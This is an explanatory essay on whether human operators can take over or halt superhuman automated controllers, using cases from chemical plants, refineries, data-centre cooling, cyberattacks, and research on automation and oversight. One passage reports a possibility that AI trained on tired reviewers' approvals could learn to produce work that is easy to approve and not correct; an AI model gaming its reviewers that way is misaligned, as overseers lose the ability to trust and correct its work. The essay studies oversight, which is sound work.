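# Whether people can serve as the fallback for superhuman AI systems: lessons from taking over automated plants

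## What human fallback means and what it requires

Human fallback is the plan that a person will take control of an automated system, or stop it, when the system fails or when people can no longer trust it. Chemical plants, aircraft and power grids have long relied on such plans, as do many proposals for using artificial intelligence safely. All these plans depend on the person being able to handle whatever situation the machine leaves behind. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that operators who only watch a machine lose the skills they need to take over. A newer difficulty arises when the machine has been running the process in a way that no person has ever run it.

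A distillation column is a tall steel vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it, so that the lighter substance leaves as vapour at the top and the heavier one collects as liquid at the bottom. Suppose that for eight months a learned optimizer, a program that worked out its strategy by trial and error on a simulator, has chosen the column's settings. It has cut the steam bill, and it has moved the column to an operating point (a set of temperatures, flows, pressures and other values) that none of the operators ever used, with less steam, a lower pressure, and a product that only just meets the purity in the contract. At two in the morning, the server that runs the optimizer fails. The column keeps boiling. Simpler controllers hold the last targets they received, and two valves that the optimizer moved directly stay where they were. Those positions suited a dry evening, but it is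 now raining. The rain cools the shell, more vapour condenses inside it, and the liquid at the bottom starts to rise. The only operator on shift has never had to manage the column at this operating point herself.

The scene is fiction, but learned controllers do run some real columns. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that the supplier Yokogawa sponsored, describes one in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column's owner reports more than four years of operation without trouble from the AI model.

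### Takeover, halt and return to rules

The operator has three courses open to her, and people call all of them fallback.

The operator can take over the column and keep it running, or she can halt it, which stops the separation for the time being. A pause is a halt of limited length, after which the same system resumes. A halt solves her problem only if it ends in a safe state, in which people can leave the process alone without harm growing. A column full of hot, flammable liquid does not reach that state immediately. The heat and feed have to stop, and the cooling usually has to stay on.

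Or she can hand the column to a rule-based controller, conventional automation that follows fixed, written rules. A standard design for this is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes it as a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted, a simple safe controller on standby, and a monitor that determines which one is in control. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) used a similar switch to test a learned optimizer on the cooling plants of two large facilities. They alternated it day by day with the existing rule-based controller and discarded the first two hours of data after each handover so that one controller's effects would not distort the other's results. The precaution also implies that any successor, human or machine, takes over the plant in the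 condition the previous controller left it.

Official advice tends to treat these options as one. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, tells the owners of critical infrastructure to have failsafes that "revert to traditional automation or manual". The two are very different for the person on shift. Operators at Yokkaichi can switch the AI off and go back to conventional operation. But before the plant had the AI, that meant adjusting two valves on the column by hand about every 15 minutes, because ordinary automation could not handle the task. Unless the plant has since built a rule-based substitute, operators who switch off the AI have to take over the work themselves.

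### The layers of plant control

The tasks an operator takes over depend on which part of the control system has failed. Skogestad (2022), a chemical engineer at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, divides plant control into layers by speed. The basic controllers at the bottom work in seconds. Each typically uses one measurement and moves one valve to hold that measurement at a target, called the setpoint. A supervisory layer above them adjusts their setpoints over minutes. At the top, an optimizer searches over hours for the targets that make the most money. His lecture slides, *Part 2. Decomposition*, compare this to riding a bicycle, where the rider has to balance, then stay half a metre from the edge of the road, and only then choose which road to take.

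Operators appear at several levels of this scheme. According to the slides, an operator can take the place of the automatic optimizer, which industry rarely uses, and manual control is still common.

*Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) explains that machine learning can replace either of the upper layers. If a learned optimizer only sends targets to the basic controllers, they keep working when it fails and hold the plant near its last targets for as long as conditions allow. An optimizer that moves the valves itself has no lower layer of controllers to take over when it fails. Yokogawa (2022) describes the Yokkaichi controller as an AI that sets valves directly, in an area where operators had previously entered the positions by hand.

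Plants also have layers whose only job is protection. Akintoye and Harrow (2016) list them in order in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*. Alarms come after the control system. They signal an abnormal condition and rely on the operator to respond. The safety instrumented system comes next. It has separate sensors, logic and valves that bring the plant to a safe state when a physical limit is passed, whatever the main controller does. In the scene above, it would presumably act if the liquid rose far enough.

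When a plant relies on an operator as a fallback, engineers put a number on how much the operator's response reduces risk, and somebody has to justify that number. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from the British safety regulator HSE, distinguishes two kinds of safety alarm that need a human response. The first kind cuts the risk of a major accident by a factor of up to 10, which means it fails at least one in every ten times the plant needs it. The second kind is one for which the designers claim a factor of more than 10. The alarm and the operator then count together as a safety instrumented system, and the standard for such systems applies to them.

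### Why an optimizer runs a plant near its limits

The optimizer's task has a simple mathematical form, which the same lecture slides set out:

minimize J(u, x, d), subject to g(u, x, d) ≤ 0

Here J is the cost of feed and energy minus the value of the products, u is everything the controller can set, x is the internal state of the plant, and d is disturbances such as the weather. The function g collects the limits on quality, equipment, safety and the environment. If J keeps falling all the way to a limit, the best setting is at that limit. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, calls such a limit an active constraint. For a driver who wants to reach the airport as early as possible, the active constraint is the speed limit, or full engine power on a steep hill. For a plant, the minimum product purity is an active constraint, because extra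 purity takes energy and the customer does not pay for it.

A loosely controlled variable wanders, so operators have to keep it some distance from its limit. Steadier control allows a smaller margin. Yokogawa gives this as an advantage of conventional advanced control, which reduces deviations and so lets a plant run closer to its performance limits. A better optimizer can run the plant closer still.

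Not every optimized plant runs close to an accident. Some limits are commercial, such as a purity limit, where crossing it spoils a batch. Some optimal settings are far from any limit, just as a marathon runner's best pace is well below full power. Such settings can still be unfamiliar. The cooling optimizer that Luo and colleagues tested saved about 9% and 13% of the energy at its two sites, partly because it sometimes made the condenser water colder than the rule-based controller did. This used more power in the cooling towers but saved a larger amount in the chillers.

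Unfamiliar points are also risky because an optimizer is constrained only by the limits that people have written down. The cooling plants had 59 limits on the controller's actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. Facility managers could easily say whether a particular situation was acceptable but found it very hard to list all the limits in advance. An experienced operator may well avoid some combination of settings without ever having had a reason to tell anyone.

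### The conditions for a takeover

The operator in the scene, however skilled, can succeed only if somebody notices the failure first. Akintoye and Harrow recount that at the Buncefield oil depot in England, a level sensor failed, so the high-level alarm never reached the operator. An independent safety switch also failed, the tank overflowed, and an explosion followed. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that when AI acts directly on a process, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

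She also needs enough time. The condition is an inequality:

t_notice + t_understand + t_act < T_budget

- t_notice runs from the first sign of trouble until a person registers it.
- t_understand is the time that person needs to work out what is happening and to decide what to do. It can be long. Bainbridge mentions operators of manually controlled plants who came in a quarter to half an hour before their turn, to get a feel for the process.
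- t_act is the time it takes to carry out the decision.
- T_budget, the time budget, runs from the first sign of trouble to the moment after which nobody can prevent the harm. That moment comes before the accident itself, because valves take time to close and hot vessels take time to cool.

The nearest quantity in engineering practice is the process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, defines it as the period from a failure to the hazardous event, if the safety function does not act. Akintoye and Harrow cite a similar definition, but their formula starts the clock later, at the alarm:

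process safety time = (value at the limit − value at the alarm) ÷ rate of change

They applied it to the design of a distillation column for xylene, an industrial solvent and raw material, and checked the results on a simulator. In one case they blocked the vapour line at the top. The normal pressure was 0.6 bar above atmospheric, the alarm was set at 0.9 and the vessel's limit was 5.3. To leave an operator 20 minutes after the alarm, the pressure could rise by no more than 0.22 bar a minute on average, but it rose faster. Two other cases, a compressor that overheated and a column that ran empty, also left too little time. In all three, the operator had well under the 20 to 30 minutes that industry guidance recommends as a minimum for a safety alarm that depends on an operator. The two engineers concluded that these alarms could not count as effective protection. None of the cases involved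 a learned optimizer, so operators can run short of time even without AI.

The choice of starting point matters when an optimizer shifts the plant, because a calculation that starts at the alarm leaves out any loss of earlier warning. Suppose the optimizer raised the normal pressure of that column from 0.6 to 0.8 bar. For a given rate of rise, the time from alarm to limit would stay the same. But the pressure would have to rise only 0.1 bar to reach the alarm, instead of 0.3, so an attentive operator would lose two thirds of her early warning.

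The person must also have the skill to run the process by hand and the authority to do so. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plant owners to cover this authority in their contracts with suppliers, which should state when AI features can be switched off and give the operator control over that decision.

Finally, the state has to be recoverable, meaning that the person who takes over can still reach an acceptable outcome with the skill they actually have. Control engineers apply the same condition in a Simplex design, where the monitor must switch to the backup controller while that controller can still bring the system back. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) treats the description of this "recoverable region" as the constraint on a safe switching rule. A human operator also has a recoverable region, which is wider for an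 expert than for a novice and harder to map than a controller's.

Halting the plant is easier for the operator than taking over control. Someone or something must still notice the problem and act in time, but if a safe state is within reach and the route to it is simple, the operator doesn't need a feel for how the plant behaves at an unfamiliar operating point. If the plant returns to rule-based control instead, the rule-based controller, rather than the operator, must be able to recover from whatever state the optimizer left the plant in.

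### What "superhuman" means here

For fallback purposes, a system is superhuman if it does its task better than any person can, even if it does nothing else well. A controller may run one column better than any operator could and be useless on the column next to it. The usual evidence doesn't show that a system meets this standard. Luo and colleagues compared their optimizer with a rule-based controller, and a test at a plant can compare an optimizer only with the operators who work there.

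A takeover is harder when the controller outperforms people by running the plant in conditions they have not worked in. If it does better only because it is steadier and never tires, and it keeps the plant in the conditions people have always run it in, the person taking over finds a familiar situation, and the controller's better performance does not make the takeover harder.

The same question now arises outside industry. AI agents are general-purpose AI models that take many steps with software tools towards a goal. They carry out tasks that would take a skilled person many hours, and people approve few or none of the individual steps. If an agent fails near the end of such a task, the person who steps in takes over work that no one has followed closely.

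### Three views

Some hold that people can take over from such systems if they train for it and keep in practice. Others hold that they cannot, because the skill fades, the time is too short or the situation is too unfamiliar, and that a plan relying on them gives false comfort. A third group would stop the system rather than have a person continue its task. Someone can hold different views for different processes, such as favoring takeover for a slow distillation column and an automatic halt for a fast reactor.

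Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how much skill a person keeps after months or years of watching a machine do the work, how far superhuman systems take a process from conditions people know, and whether a competent person can carry on from there. The case for stopping depends on whether a safe state exists, how long it lasts, and how much stopping would harm the people who rely on the process. Anyone who relies on a person to take over or to halt the system has to show that the person will find out in time and that the system will stop when told to.

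## The case that trained operators can take over

The case for takeover is that a person can take over from a learned controller if engineers plan for this from the start, keep the AI within limits and make sure operators practise. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, which owns the column in Yokkaichi, told a Yokogawa conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier", according to Control Global.

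Operators also take over from automation as part of their normal work. Yokogawa (2022) describes experienced staff who halt the automatic controls and enter their own settings when, for example, rain suddenly changes the air temperature. It calls this a common issue at many companies' plants, though it had a reason to stress the problem because it was offering its AI as the remedy. Still, if operators do this regularly, takeover is an ordinary skill, partly because conventional automation fails often enough to keep them in practice.

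### The column at Yokkaichi

The Yokkaichi column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. ENEOS Materials chose it because operators still had to keep adjusting two of its valves to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The company did not want to replace conventional control where it already worked well.

The engineers gave the AI control in stages. They trained it on a simulator of the plant, and trained it further when its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear. They also checked how it would have acted during past problems and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. For six months the AI only made recommendations, and operators typed in the settings they accepted. After that, it controlled the valves directly. Fixed rules limited what it could do, and the plant's alarms and interlocks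 (automatic mechanisms that block an action unless certain conditions hold) stayed active. The companies also planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned.

The AI ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any output below specification. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and lasted almost a year in all. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the AI kept the column under control while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and used 40% less steam than manual control had. The same model kept working after the plant made modifications during the shutdown, and the AI has stayed in routine use since.

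All of this comes from the companies involved or from the article that Yokogawa sponsored. Even if the figures are right, they measure the AI's reliability. Operators never took over manually during the 840 hours, so the run didn't test whether a takeover would work. Neither Yokogawa nor Control Global describes operators having to take the column back later.

The staged approach is better evidence that trained operators can take over than the length of the AI's run is. Operators reviewed the AI's recommendations for six months before it ran the column alone, so they had seen how it would run the column. They also had the authority to switch it off. They had been adjusting the valves about every 15 minutes, so the column could presumably be left alone for about that long in normal conditions, which gives a person some time to think.

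The operators' skills were also fresh in 2022, because they had done this task by hand until the trials began. Since then the AI has made the adjustments, one round every 15 minutes, so the operators have missed about 35,000 rounds of practice in each full year of operation.

The AI also runs the column somewhat differently from the way the operators did, or it could not have cut the steam by 40%. An operator who took over could go back to the old way and accept the higher steam bill. This may be the best argument for takeover at a plant of this kind, because she would only need to return the process to conditions that people know, and could leave the optimizing for later. Whether she could do so depends on how far the process is from those conditions and how long the return takes, and the companies give no figures for either.

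### A refinery and Google's cooling plants

The wider ENEOS group also uses AI on a much larger unit, the one at its Kawasaki refinery that first separates crude oil into lighter and heavier products. Continuous AI operation began there in January 2024. ENEOS (2024) says the system, developed with the Japanese software company Preferred Networks, controls 24 key operating factors by adjusting 13 valves at the same time. The unit has as many as 930 sensors to monitor. The two companies report that AI operation is more stable and efficient than manual operation, including when the refinery switches from one crude oil to another.

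Here too, people had done the job before, though it took years of experience. But whoever takes over at Kawasaki must coordinate thirteen valves instead of two, possibly during a switch between crude oils. The announcement does not describe how operators would take back control of the unit or whether they rehearse it.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI that controls cooling in Google's data centres. Operators can leave AI mode whenever they like, and the cooling then returns to conventional rules. Every five minutes, the AI takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how possible actions would affect energy use, and picks the best one that meets the safety constraints. It discards actions whose effects it cannot predict with confidence. The local control system checks the chosen action against its own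 limits before carrying it out. Google reported average energy savings of around 30% after a few months.

Google also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety. Defenders of takeover have this sort of limit in mind. However, Gamble and Gao expected to widen the range as the technology matured, which would weaken the safeguard. Even within the narrow range, the AI found ways of cooling that surprised the operators, such as using winter weather to make the water colder than normal.

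The surprise mattered little for safety, because when an operator switches off this AI, rules take over the cooling and the operator does not have to run it by hand. The later experiments by Luo and colleagues tested such a return to rules far more thoroughly than anyone is known to have tested a takeover at Yokkaichi. They ran for three months at each of two sites, a university and a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Control changed hands every day, so it must have gone back to the rules dozens of times. This is good evidence that a plant can fall back from a learned optimizer, at least where rules can do the job. But a program took over each time, so we learn little from the experiments about whether a person could.

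### When people lost their computers

Evidence about people has to come from companies that lost their computers for other reasons. In the early hours of 19 March 2019, ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays) struck the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro. The company announced that day, in *Hydro subject to cyber-attack* (2019), that it had isolated all its plants and was switching to manual operation "as far as possible". Production lines had stopped at some of its 170 plants while others were switching to manual work, according to Briggs (2019) in a piece published by Microsoft, *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*.

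The fallback worked in most of the company. Two days after the attack, most operations were running again with more manual control than usual. The trade publication MSSP Alert reported no safety issues up to then, but said the company had needed extra staff. Some sites pulled old reference manuals out of filing cabinets and called in retired employees. After a week, Norsk Hydro (2019) described production as normal in every business area except Extruded Solutions, which makes aluminium profiles and was producing at 70–80%. The company put the cost of that first full week at 300–350 million Norwegian kroner. Norsk Hydro's *Cyber-attack on Hydro*, a later summary, puts the total at about 800 million.

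The plants lacked information most of all. In BusinessLIVE's *Norsk Hydro cyberattack highlights the crucial role of technology* (2019), the chief financial officer said the critical task was to find customers' orders and the recipes for filling them. One Belgian plant carried on almost as normal because its sales manager distrusted the IT system and printed out all the orders every Monday. At other plants, people searched through wastepaper for customer data. Havtil's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, a feature from the Norwegian safety regulator, also explains that the company's hydropower stations escaped the attack because Norwegian rules require their systems to be separate from the company's IT platform.

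These differences between sites support the claim that preparation decides whether a fallback works, though in Belgium the preparation came from one man's habit. They are weaker evidence about taking over from an optimizer, because the smelters kept going with manual processes that somebody at the company still knew, and no learned controller had first moved them to conditions that nobody had worked in. On some lines, the fallback was simply to stop.

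On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers used the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine to open circuit breakers remotely, and about 225,000 customers lost power. At one company, they disconnected 30 substations for three hours from about 3:35 p.m., according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint report by E-ISAC, an American information-sharing centre for the electricity industry, and SANS, a security training institute. The attackers also erased computers and disabled the devices that linked substations to the control network, which made it harder to restore power remotely.

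After the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, people restored the supply by hand. CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* notes that operators had to intervene at the substations and that the control centre switched to manual mode. The longest outages lasted about six hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine*. When American investigators reported in February 2016, two months after the attack, all three power companies were still operating under constraints.

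The case shows that skilled people can quickly retake control of a system even when someone has sabotaged their tools. But they started from a simpler situation than an operator taking over a distillation column would. The substations were already disconnected, and staff had to reconnect equipment in a network they knew. A column operator would have to keep a hot, moving process within its limits while working out what the previous controller had been doing.

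CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* advises companies to rehearse plans for safe operation or shutdown that assume the control system is actively working against them. This advice applies to AI as well. A drill in which the AI only stops responding would leave out the harder case, in which the operator can't be sure that the readings on her screen are true.

### Proving that a plant can run without AI

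In guidance published in December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and agencies from five other countries tell owners of industrial plants that use AI to set thresholds for going back to systems without it. They also tell owners to write into their safety and emergency procedures how staff can bypass or replace the AI. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend training people to check AI outputs against other evidence, including separate sensors and their own senses.

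The agencies are more cautious than some of the companies. They advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, and they write that large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings. A controller that sets valves itself while operators only watch, as at Yokkaichi, comes close to what the agencies want limited. But the guidance is voluntary, and owners choose their own thresholds.

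A more demanding proposal from the debate on AI safety would make fallback something that a plant has to demonstrate. The plant would have to be able to run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and without months of preparation. The proposal has several parts:

- Written triggers tell staff when to switch the AI off or reduce it to giving advice. Examples are faulty sensor data, erratic control, a plant that is approaching the limits of its safety instrumented system, or an operator's judgment that the AI's advice does not fit what she sees.
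- The operator at the console has the authority to declare an AI emergency without waiting for specialists. The shift supervisor decides how long the AI stays off and whether to shut the unit down. Cybersecurity staff investigate but have no veto over urgent safety decisions.
- Drills measure how long it takes to stabilize the unit by hand, with a target of perhaps 30 minutes. The plant also records the errors people make without AI and the share of staff who have taken part.
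- After a failure, engineers find the cause before the AI returns. It comes back as an adviser first, while people run the unit and compare its advice with their own decisions.

The proposal includes an imagined drill at a distillation column that has had an AI optimizer for about three years. The team expects to stabilize the column in 15 to 30 minutes but discovers that it would take considerably longer. Newer staff are unsure of the normal manual settings, and one junior operator has seen the column run without the optimizer only in training slides. No plant supplied data for this scenario, so it illustrates what a drill might uncover but is not evidence.

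At Yokkaichi, this would be a serious test. If operators still had to adjust the valves by hand, they would make 288 rounds of adjustments in 72 hours, spread over nine eight-hour shifts, so several crews would have to show that they could do it. The test would also be fairly cheap. If the AI uses 40% less steam than people do, the plant would use about two thirds more steam than it does under the AI, but only for three days. It would also risk spoiling some product.

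The same test would show much less at one of Google's data centres, because the site could pass by running its cooling on the old rules for three days without anyone taking over. If a plant relies on people, its test plan therefore has to list the tasks they will do by hand.

If staff know the date of the test, they can bring the column back to familiar settings before they switch the AI off. This would show that they can run it by hand, which is useful, but not that they can take over from whatever state the AI has left it in. A surprise drill would test that, but on a live column it would carry some of the danger it is meant to guard against. Simulators avoid that danger, and researchers have used them to study how people perform after long periods of automation.

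Drills matter more because companies adopt these systems partly to depend less on experienced people. ENEOS and Preferred Networks say they want to depend less on technicians' varying skill. When ENEOS Materials formally adopted the Yokkaichi AI in 2023, its head of production technology mentioned the retirement of experienced staff among the industry's problems. Norsk Hydro could still call in retired employees who remembered how to work without computers, but an operator who joined the Yokkaichi plant after 2022 may never have run the column by hand unless the plant arranged it.

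## The case that operators cannot take over

Lisanne Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London, set out the case against takeover in a five-page paper. Researchers still start from it. The editorial *Automation, artificial intelligence and robotics* introduces a special issue that the journal *Ergonomics* published for the paper's fortieth anniversary.

The argument is that engineers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. One of these is taking over when something goes wrong, but automation also takes away much of what a person needs to do that.

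### Skill, knowledge and a picture of the plant

Manual skill fades first. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, because they know how far to move a valve and when. Beginners overshoot, and the process swings around the target. Operators lose this feel without practice, so Bainbridge concluded that a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time watching a machine may now be an inexperienced one. If the temperature swings after such a person takes over, it is hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was too large. People also usually take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

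Operators also need to understand how the process behaves to work out what to do in an unfamiliar situation. They gain this knowledge by using it and seeing what happens. People taught it in a classroom, without practical exercises, will probably not understand or remember much of it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. The column at Yokkaichi has been in the same position as those plants since 2022.

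Even a skilled operator needs to understand what the plant is doing now. People controlling a process remember the readings less than their conclusions about it, such as what they expect the temperature to do next and what they plan to do about it. Manual operators allowed 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build this understanding, which could be most or all of the minimum time that industry guidance recommends for responding to a safety alarm. The comparison is rough because those operators were preparing for a whole shift, and someone in an emergency may need to know less. But anyone who has to act immediately will have very little information to act on.

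### Watching a controller that does the job better

Operators who no longer run the plant are supposed to watch it. Studies going back to 1950 found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge therefore concluded that automatic alarms have to detect rare faults, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

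Automatic control can also hide a fault. Suppose dirt slowly builds up in the heater of a distillation column. The controller opens the steam valve a little further each day, and the temperature stays on target. Once the valve is fully open, the temperature starts to fall. Anyone watching only the temperature would have seen nothing wrong for weeks, and the operator who takes over has no more steam to add. Bainbridge wanted control systems to detect unusual changes like the valve's, so that they would "fail obviously".

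Better alarms would not solve the deepest problem, which is how a person can tell whether the controller's decisions are good. Bainbridge's argument has three steps:

- If people can specify the decisions completely, a computer makes them faster than a person, takes more factors into account and applies more exact criteria. Nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly.
- The operator can therefore only judge, at a more general level, whether the decisions look acceptable.
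- But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which decisions to accept.

"The human monitor has been given an impossible task", she wrote.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) compares human experts with AI models on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions. The experts answer about 65% correctly and the leading model about 94%, though the comparison is imperfect. If an expert overruled the model every time they disagreed, the final score would fall to the expert's 65%.

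*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models the problem mathematically. In this model, people who receive advice from an AI count some evidence twice because they do not allow for how much the AI's information overlaps with their own. Once the AI is capable enough, it does better alone than with a person making the final decision. If people learned to allow for the overlap, human help would stay useful for longer. The result is a theorem about decisions and does not test whether anyone can run a plant.

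The impossible task is also only part of monitoring. An operator who can't tell whether the optimizer has chosen the best steam flow may still see that the pressure is approaching the vessel's limit. She can catch gross errors like this without being better than the machine. Subtle errors are harder, such as an odd-looking setting that might be either a clever saving or the start of a failure.

### What a superhuman optimizer adds

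The operators Bainbridge described were losing a skill that they or their predecessors once had. But if a learned optimizer has moved a plant to a new operating point, there is no old skill to preserve, because nobody has ever run the plant there by hand.

Engineers saw a milder form of this before learned optimizers. Model predictive control, a conventional method, uses a model of the plant to predict the effects of each move. Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC* quotes Richard McCormick, who uses such methods to push a process against several limits "simultaneously and continuously". This removes the operator's "safety cushion", so when a person takes over, moving the plant away from one limit may bring it closer to another.

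A simple model shows why skill from the old operating point may not carry over. Suppose the temperature is off target by an amount e, and the operator corrects it by moving the steam valve by K × e. If G is how strongly the temperature responds to the valve, the error after the correction is:

new error = (1 − K × G) × e

At the settings she knows, the operator has learned from experience to choose K so that K × G is about 1, which removes the error in one move. Suppose the column responds two and a half times as strongly at the new operating point. The same choice of K then leaves an error of −1.5e, which is larger than the original error and in the opposite direction. If she keeps correcting this way, the swings grow and she does no better than a beginner. A real operator would notice and make smaller moves, but she would have to learn the column's new behavior in the middle of an emergency.

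The optimizer may also fail when conditions are unusual. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, warns in Havtil's *five ai paradoxes* that machine learning has trouble with anything outside the data it learned from. If so, the operator may have to handle an unfamiliar operating point and an unusual disturbance at once.

Operators who have never run a plant the way its AI does might still learn to take over. ENEOS Materials trained its AI on a simulator of the plant. If a simulator is good enough to train a controller to run a column in a new way, operators could presumably use it to practise taking over while the column is running that way. The case against takeover is therefore strongest for plants where operators never get such practice, and for failures the simulator does not include.

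AI agents raise the same problem in programming and office work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who learn a task with an agent's help may never develop the skill they need to take over when it fails. They cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, arguing that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen.

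Mitchell and colleagues also describe a danger that didn't exist in Bainbridge's plants. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers count those approvals as successes, training could favour work that is easy to approve over work that is correct. For now this is only a possibility. Their evidence for fading skills is also mixed, and includes programmers' own accounts and early measurements of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. It gives reason to expect worse oversight but doesn't show how often a person fails to finish a task that an agent has dropped.

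### Practice and its limits

Bainbridge preferred to automate shutdown where it is simple and cheap, but she did not think takeover was hopeless and proposed ways to keep operators capable. The most direct was to let them run the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Some operators evidently wanted this. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

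When a learned optimizer runs the column, manual practice has the same weakness as an announced drill if operators first return the column to familiar settings. Practising at the optimizer's operating point is riskier. Either way, the company gives up some of the savings it bought the optimizer for.

Bainbridge also proposed simulator training. A very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, however, and engineers may not know how the plant would behave during a fault that they can predict but that has never happened. She therefore recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies, and thought it inadequate to expect operators to handle unfamiliar events by looking up procedures. She found it ironic that companies train people to follow instructions and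 then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

This limit matters more when an optimizer has found a new way to run a plant. A plant that has run in much the same way for thirty years has probably had many of its possible faults, and somebody may remember them. Nobody has much experience of what can go wrong at a new operating point. General strategies may help, but they take time to apply, and Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers mainly when they were not under time pressure.

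Another option is to change the controller. Bainbridge wrote that if people must follow the controller's decisions in detail, it has to use methods and work at a pace that they can follow, even if this is less efficient. A superhuman optimizer could then have to give up part of the performance that makes it superhuman.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest similar remedies for AI agents, including regular work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether the reviewer catches them. Bainbridge had warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures, because operators would stop trusting it. Companies might avoid this loss of trust by telling reviewers in advance that they plant errors and showing them afterwards which ones they planted.

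All these remedies cost money, and the need for them is easy to overlook when the automation works well. Operators of the most successful systems rarely have to step in, so they get the least practice on the job and may need the most training.

### Who takes the blame

An operator who cannot help may still be held responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human takes the blame for an accident over which they had limited control, and this protects the technology's reputation.

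One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water because they thought there was too much of it. A presidential commission concluded that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. But the operators had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know. They had to infer it from another tank, which misled them because it stayed full. The case supports the argument against takeover because the operators' intervention made the accident worse and they then took much of the blame.

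The rules for approving automation can also make a failed handover look like the operator's fault. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the automation handed control to the pilots. They stalled the aircraft, and it crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Elish points out that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified amount of time to take control. If the handover then goes wrong, the certified equipment has not malfunctioned, so the pilot appears to be at fault.

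Some accidents do not follow this pattern. When the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that investigators had worked on the case for months before it became public. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall. Her cases show how blame can fall on operators, mainly in American public opinion, but they do not show how often this happens or whom a court would hold liable.

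Having a person oversee a flawed system can also help it win approval. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people cannot provide the required oversight, and that the policies create a false sense of security, which lets agencies and vendors avoid accountability for harm. One of his cases is Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced with the help of a commercial risk score. The state's supreme court allowed such scores in 2016, partly because judges remained free to disagree with them.

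A plant may meet its safety target only by assuming that an operator's response to an alarm cuts the risk from a type of failure tenfold. If the operator cannot help, that risk is ten times the calculated figure.

Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm and to give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would review the case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. Under a similar rule, a plant owner who relied on operators as the fallback would have to show, before putting the optimizer into service, that they can take over from the conditions in which it will run the plant.

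## The case for stopping the system instead of taking it over

A plant owner who plans to stop the process when the optimizer fails does not have to prove that operators could run it. Fully closing the steam valve removes the heat however strongly the column responds to small movements of the valve, so an unfamiliar operating point matters much less than in a takeover.

A simple device can stop the system automatically when a measurement passes a limit, so no one has to judge whether the controller's decisions are good. Engineers can test the device regularly. A needless stop loses some production, but that is usually less harmful than a needless takeover, which can upset a plant that was running well.

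After a shutdown, someone still has to restart the plant. Bainbridge noted that a plant may run and shut down automatically but need people to start it up. In that case, stopping the plant only postpones the need for skill, but the operators can then prepare, call in help and bring the plant up at settings they know.

### Bainbridge's shutdown rule

Bainbridge's rule for choosing a fallback depends on how costly a shutdown is and how fast the failure develops:

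- Where shutdown is simple and cheap, the plant should shut down automatically.
- An operator can do it by hand if the process can run on for several minutes while she works out what is happening.
- If a failure takes only seconds, as it can in a pressurized water reactor, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, "whatever the investment needed".
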